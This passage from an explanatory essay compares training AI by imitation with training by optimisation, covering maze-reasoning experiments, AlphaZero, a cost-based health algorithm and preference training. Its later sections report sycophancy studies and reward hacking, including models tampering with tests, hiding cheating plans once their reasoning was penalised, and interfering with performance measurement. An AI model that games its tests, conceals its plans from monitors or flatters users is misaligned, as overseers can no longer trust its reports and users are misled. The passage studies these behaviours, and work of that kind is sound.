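A model trained on the final solution and its step-by-step explanation, with the reasoning deleted, did worse than with no training at all. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs examples of how the expert handles mistakes and dead ends, and that the structure of the reasoning matters far more than its content.

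The second conclusion goes too far. When an engineer replaces 70 per cent of the digits at random, the correct digit still appears 37 per cent of the time (30 per cent are untouched, and a tenth of the replacements are correct by luck), while each wrong digit appears 7 per cent of the time. A model that chooses the most likely digit will usually be right, for the same reason that a model trained on weak chess players can play better than they do. When every digit is random, the model has nothing left to learn and its score collapses. A solution with a wrong final answer may also consist mostly of correct steps. Shuffling the steps damages content as well as structure, because a step may use a number that no earlier step has calculated.

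*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that the content can be irrelevant. The researchers trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the squares a standard search algorithm had examined, and the correct path. They then swapped the logs between mazes, so each log was well formed but unrelated to its maze.

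The models trained on swapped logs did about as well as those trained on the right ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Both did better than models trained on the paths alone. Even models trained on the right logs sometimes wrote an invalid log followed by a correct path. This experiment had no correct signal hidden in noise, so the models must have gained something other than information from writing a log. The extra text may simply give a model more computation before it answers.

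The results of the two experiments are easier to reconcile than the claims based on them, because a log from the wrong maze is still orderly from start to finish, while shuffled reasoning is not. But Li and colleagues did not swap whole solutions between problems, and results from small models trained only on mazes may not apply to a large model trained on text about mathematics. It is unclear how much a large model gains from learning the expert's reasons and how much from learning to write at length.

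The maze results are a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as a reliable account of how it reached its answer. *Position* (2025) argues against calling such text "thinking" and warns that the label creates false confidence. Training a model on an expert's reasoning may improve its answers without making it reach them for the expert's reasons.

### When imitation is enough

Imitation works best when the learner can see whatever the expert is responding to. A camera shows the edges of a lane, so an imitator can learn to stay between them, but it doesn't pick up the siren that made the driver pull over. Adding a microphone would help there, but the brake light shows that developers also need to check whether a new input reveals the expert's past actions. Testing on recorded data won't expose this problem, because the misleading clue improves the score. To find it, developers have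 to let the imitator act, in a simulator if necessary.

The data also need to include mistakes and recoveries, at least in tasks with many steps. An expert can provide some of these deliberately, such as by letting the car drift towards the edge of the lane and then steering back. DAgger finds the imitator's own mistakes, and training a language model on solutions that include dead ends may have a similar effect. Errors can't compound in a task with a single step, such as recognising one letter. With $T=1$, Ross and Bagnell's bound is $\varepsilon$, and a low error rate on the expert's examples is enough if new cases are like the old ones.

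Finally, the learner must be able to do what the expert did. The planning program that played Mario had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the result of each move, while its imitators had only features of the screen image and a simple formula. Even with DAgger, the best imitator covered about 3,000 units of a course more than 4,200 units long. A developer can choose a stronger learner or a narrower task. The 13-billion-weight model that failed to match ChatGPT in general came within four points of it on factual questions after training on 6,000 examples of such questions.

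## Changing the target instead of copying people

Recruiters' decisions, strangers' messages and grandmasters' moves record what people did, but the designers wanted good employees, pleasant conversation and chess wins. Designers can sometimes train a system directly for the result they want instead of correcting the data, an approach that has worked best in chess.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, learned chess without seeing a human game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights, and had it play against itself. For any position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an expected result $v$ between −1 and 1. Before each move, the program ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue,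 favouring moves the network rated highly. It then chose a move at random, in proportion to how often the simulations had tried it. At the end of the game, the program recorded the result $z$ as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, and adjusted the network to reduce this loss:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\ln p_a$$

The first term moves the predicted result towards the real one. In the second, $\pi_a$ is the share of simulations that tried move $a$. This term trains the network to imitate its own search, which usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Another small term, left out here, discourages very large weights.

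Suppose the network began with the error from the invented chess example, in which a queen sacrifice won 81 per cent of experts' games but would win only 6 per cent if a player made it in every position. Ignoring draws, the network would start by valuing the sacrifice at $v=0.81-0.19=0.62$. In self-play it would keep sacrificing its queen and lose about 94 per cent of those games, which would supply the losing sacrifices that the experts' games lacked. Each defeat adds $(-1-0.62)^2$, or about 2.6, to the training loss, while each win adds only 0.14, so training pushes the value down towards −0.88. Because the network receives the whole board, it can also learn to separate the sound sacrifices, worth 0.70 on average, from the unsound ones, worth −0.90.

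A program that has learned to avoid a move could miss the few positions where that move is right. Silver and colleagues guarded against this by adding random noise to the move probabilities, so that the search sometimes tried moves the network had given a low probability.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours on 5,000 specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and losing none. It still sacrificed pieces, and in *AlphaZero*, Bratko (2018) describes a game in which the program left a knight to be captured on move 19. Stockfish took the knight and appeared to be winning, but about 20 moves later AlphaZero had a clear advantage.

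Few other tasks allow this kind of training. The rules of chess define a win exactly, a computer can simulate almost any number of games, and nobody is harmed when the program loses. Bratko contrasts chess with robotics and medicine. If a robot has no accurate simulator, every trial takes time and wears out the machine. In medicine, new cases of a disease can only occur naturally.

Even in chess, the designers had to choose the goal. AlphaZero scores a guaranteed draw the same as an even chance of winning or losing, which would be wrong for a player who needs only a draw to win a tournament.

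### A health algorithm that predicted cost

When trials are impossible, designers may still be able to choose a better label from existing records. The best evidence comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for a programme of extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the algorithm's inputs, scores and label from a large teaching hospital, along with the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

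At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same score. The algorithm had learned to predict each patient's medical costs without using race as an input, and Black and White patients with the same score did have similar costs. At the median score, for example, the following year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

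Hospitals and insurers spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

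The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table covers the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

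Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those selected for the programme. The selected group accounted for less of the total cost but more of the illness, which the programme was meant to address.

Accounts of this study often cite a larger figure: Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the automatic threshold, and would have made up 46.5 per cent without the bias. The 46.5 per cent comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. It measures the size of the problem, and none of the new labels brought the share of Black patients close to that level.

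The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers kept the same inputs and training method but used a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, although the test used records and did not measure patients' treatment under a new version.

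Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose patients at random within each range of scores.

The new label is still a substitute for health need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so a count of conditions can understate need for the same reasons that cost does. The programme is also meant for patients who would benefit from it, and they may not be the sickest. A very ill patient may gain nothing from a nurse's calls, while a healthier one avoids a hospital stay. Predicting who would benefit requires knowing what would happen to each patient with and without the programme.

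### What the better label would be in hiring

Similarly, a résumé screener could predict how well people would do the job instead of whom recruiters would choose. But supervisors' ratings are the usual measure of performance, and Obermeyer and colleagues list them, along with hiring decisions, among labels that race and gender biases affect.

In the invented firm, 120 of the 160 men hired were good at the job (75 per cent), as were 18 of the 20 women (90 per cent). Suppose managers recognise all the good men but only 12 of the 18 good women. Their ratings then show a success rate of 75 per cent for men and 60 per cent for women, and a model trained on them will score men higher, although a larger share of the women were good at the job.

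Figures that look more objective can have similar faults. Sales depend on which customers a manager assigns to each employee, and how long people stay depends partly on how their colleagues treat them. Managers also decide who gets promoted. All these measures also have the selective labels problem, because they exist only for people the firm hired.

Obermeyer and colleagues could see the fault in the cost label because they had blood tests and diagnoses to compare it with. An employer needs something similar, such as a sample of work that assessors mark without knowing who produced it. If women score higher in the anonymous marking but men score higher in the ratings, the firm has reason to distrust the ratings. Anonymous marks take time to collect and may miss skills like handling a difficult client, but even a few hundred could reveal a large discrepancy.

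### Training a chatbot on people's preferences

A chatbot's designers can't write down a rule for a good reply, and they have no clear winning outcome to aim for, like checkmate in chess. Since about 2022, most have used people's comparisons of replies instead. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT.

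They hired about 40 contractors to write good replies to prompts and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these, which is ordinary imitation. The contractors then ranked several of the model's replies to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the rankings. A reward model gives each reply a score $r$, which it fits to the comparisons by assuming that

$$P(\text{people prefer A to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

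If reply A scores one point more than reply B, for example, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Finally, the chatbot wrote new replies, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the chatbot's weights to raise the scores. Some later methods, including the DPO used in the 4chan experiment, train the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

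The contractors preferred InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time. The well-known reduction in toxicity of about 25 per cent applies only to prompts that asked for a respectful reply. Without that instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the researchers asked for toxic text, it was much more toxic. It also did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias. Training had mainly taught it to do what the prompt asked, which people usually like.

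Later models did much better on ordinary requests. *DecodingTrust* (2023) reports that, with harmless prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic was around 1 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with the 50 per cent Gehman and colleagues had found for GPT-3. The tests used different instructions, so the improvement can't be credited to preference training alone.

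### Learning what raters like

The reward model learns what people choose, even when they choose it for bad reasons. A rater who can't check a medical answer may prefer the one that sounds confident or matches what they already think. This is the usual explanation for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it should not. It fits OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update the company withdrew in April 2025.

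Recent studies suggest that the explanation is incomplete. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people compared replies. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable replies was harmless, because it is good to agree with a user who is right.

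Some of the largest differences between the collections appeared when users made unfounded moral or personal claims. Voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company could therefore reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing who judges the replies and what it asks them to judge.

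A weak preference can still have a large effect once a system optimises for it. In HH-RLHF, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 59 per cent of the comparisons where the two replies differed in agreeableness. A reward model that learned only this preference would score agreement about 0.35 higher, and a chatbot that always gave the highest-scoring reply would agree every time, even though raters preferred the less agreeable reply in 41 per cent of those comparisons. The ranking in the invented firm exaggerated the recruiters' bias in the same way. Real reward models also respond to accuracy and clarity, which can outweigh agreement.

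Companies increasingly replace human raters with a language model that follows written criteria, and those criteria can introduce the same pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with criteria that emphasised values such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models trained with criteria that played down these values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values changed behaviour in both directions.

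In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which sycophancy appears. They tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The table gives the share of responses in a test of personal advice that were sycophantic, such as those reassuring someone whose behaviour other people had condemned.

| Model | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on examples | After preference training |
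|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

Most of the increase came from fine-tuning on example replies. Across this test and two others, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of examples is more to blame than users' preferences.

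Their result doesn't fully rule out human preferences as a cause. Developers of open models often take their example replies from other companies' chatbots, which had preference training of their own, so the models could pick up raters' tastes from those replies. The three models are also small, and a company that optimises much harder for users' approval might see a larger effect.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers disagree partly because they use the word "sycophancy" for two behaviours. The team tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. When the question included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", even models with only pretraining shifted towards B, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied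 "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Models with later training abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had given with the highest confidence.

This seems to conflict with one of Yang and colleagues' tests, in which pretrained models changed correct answers to wrong ones 59 to 78 per cent of the time after a user objected. But those objections included arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues' objection gave no reason. A pretrained model may give in to an argument because it treats the argument as evidence, and later training may also make it more likely to give in when a user is displeased.

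### Reward hacking

People's approval is a vague measure, so some developers now train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as programming problems with automatic tests. The score then no longer depends on a rater's taste, but a model may learn to pass the tests without solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at an easy problem, solving it in 500 and passing by tampering with the tests in 5. Training reinforces the attempts that passed, and 99 per cent of those are real solutions. In 1,000 attempts at a very hard problem, the model might solve it once and tamper 5 times. Five-sixths of the rewarded attempts then involve tampering, so training mostly teaches the model to tamper, although it tampered no more often than on the easy problem.

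In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a reasoning model it was training on programming tasks had learned to pass tests without doing the work, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. When the researchers penalised reasoning that mentioned plans to cheat, the model learned to hide the plans and continued to cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploits in 0 to 13.9 per cent of attempts, depending on the model. Two Claude models had the lowest rate and DeepSeek-R1-Zero the highest. R1-Zero's developers trained it by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples, which may have contributed to its high rate, but one model isn't enough to establish the cause. Some models tried to change a task's constraints, especially on harder versions. The paper also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which in 2025 found OpenAI's o3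 interfering with how tasks measured its performance.

Hacking rates can be far higher in other tests. *SpecBench* (2026) reports rates of about 70 to 84 per cent for three models on one set of programming tasks and an average of 44 per cent on another. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on the first set, at 84 per cent, but a rate of zero in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. The two studies used different tasks and may not count the same behaviour as hacking, so neither rate describes the model in general.

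*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in 21 text games so that a program could detect when a model exploited one. A model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) extends the method to 89 realistic programming tasks.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026), a study of leading programming models, found that some appeared to recognise they were in an isolated test environment and still exploited it. That is a reason to be careful about assuming either that the same models would cheat a customer or that they wouldn't.

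### Inherited faults and exploited faults

A system that imitates people picks up the faults in their examples, and more data of the same kind does not remove them. A system that optimises a score can instead exploit flaws in how the score is measured, which is called reward hacking. More optimisation can make this worse, because each attempt is another chance to find a flaw. *SpecBench* reports that the gap between the measured score and the real result widened as models took more steps.

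The health algorithm falls between the two groups. Like a reward-hacking system, it had a faulty measure, but it only predicted costs and did not search for ways to exploit the fault. If a hospital rewarded a system for lowering patients' costs, the system might learn to make appointments harder to get.

Developers often combine imitation and optimisation so that each limits the other. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT to raise this quantity instead of the reward alone:

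$$r(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the model trained only to imitate the contractors, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=0.1$, a reply that has become 100 times as likely as it was under imitation loses about 0.46 points, so a trick must raise the score by more than that to be worthwhile. The penalty also slows useful discoveries. AlphaZero would have been a weaker player if its designers had penalized it for departing from grandmasters' moves.

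### Documentation and deliberately different tests

Some of these faults are easier to find if developers record where their data came from. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should have a *datasheet* with answers to standard questions about who collected the data, how they chose the labels and which people are missing from the data. A datasheet for Amazon's project would presumably have made clear whether the label was "hired".

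There is little direct evidence that datasheets make the resulting systems better. The main argument for openness is the research it has made possible. Yang and colleagues could compare the stages of training only because the developers had published a copy of the model from each stage, and they used the published data to identify the datasets most associated with sycophancy. Obermeyer and colleagues likewise needed the label and the patients' records to trace the bias to cost.

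But documentation would not have been enough in the health case, because the manufacturer and its customers' industry already knew that the algorithm predicted cost. A Society of Actuaries review of ten such algorithms had judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. The fault became visible only when researchers compared cost with a different measure of need.

Tests on altered cases, such as the name-swap test for hiring, can reveal faults that an ordinary test misses. Yao and colleagues tested for sycophancy this way, adding a sentence to a question and measuring the change. They included a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing. It had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Without the control, they would have attributed much of the effect of mentioning a letter to respect for authority.

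The measurements also show that counting how often a model changes its answer can be a misleading test of how much a claim in the question influences it. The model changes its answer only if the claim's influence is greater than the lead its own answer started with. A claim with an influence of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 5. Later training made the models' leads larger, so they changed fewer answers even where the claim influenced them just as much.

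There is some evidence that altered cases help developers find faults. In 2020 Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method for writing such tests for language software. In a small trial, practitioners who used it found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. But if developers then train a model to pass a particular set of altered cases, that set becomes another measure the model can exploit. Keeping some cases out of training, and replacing them regularly, reduces this risk.
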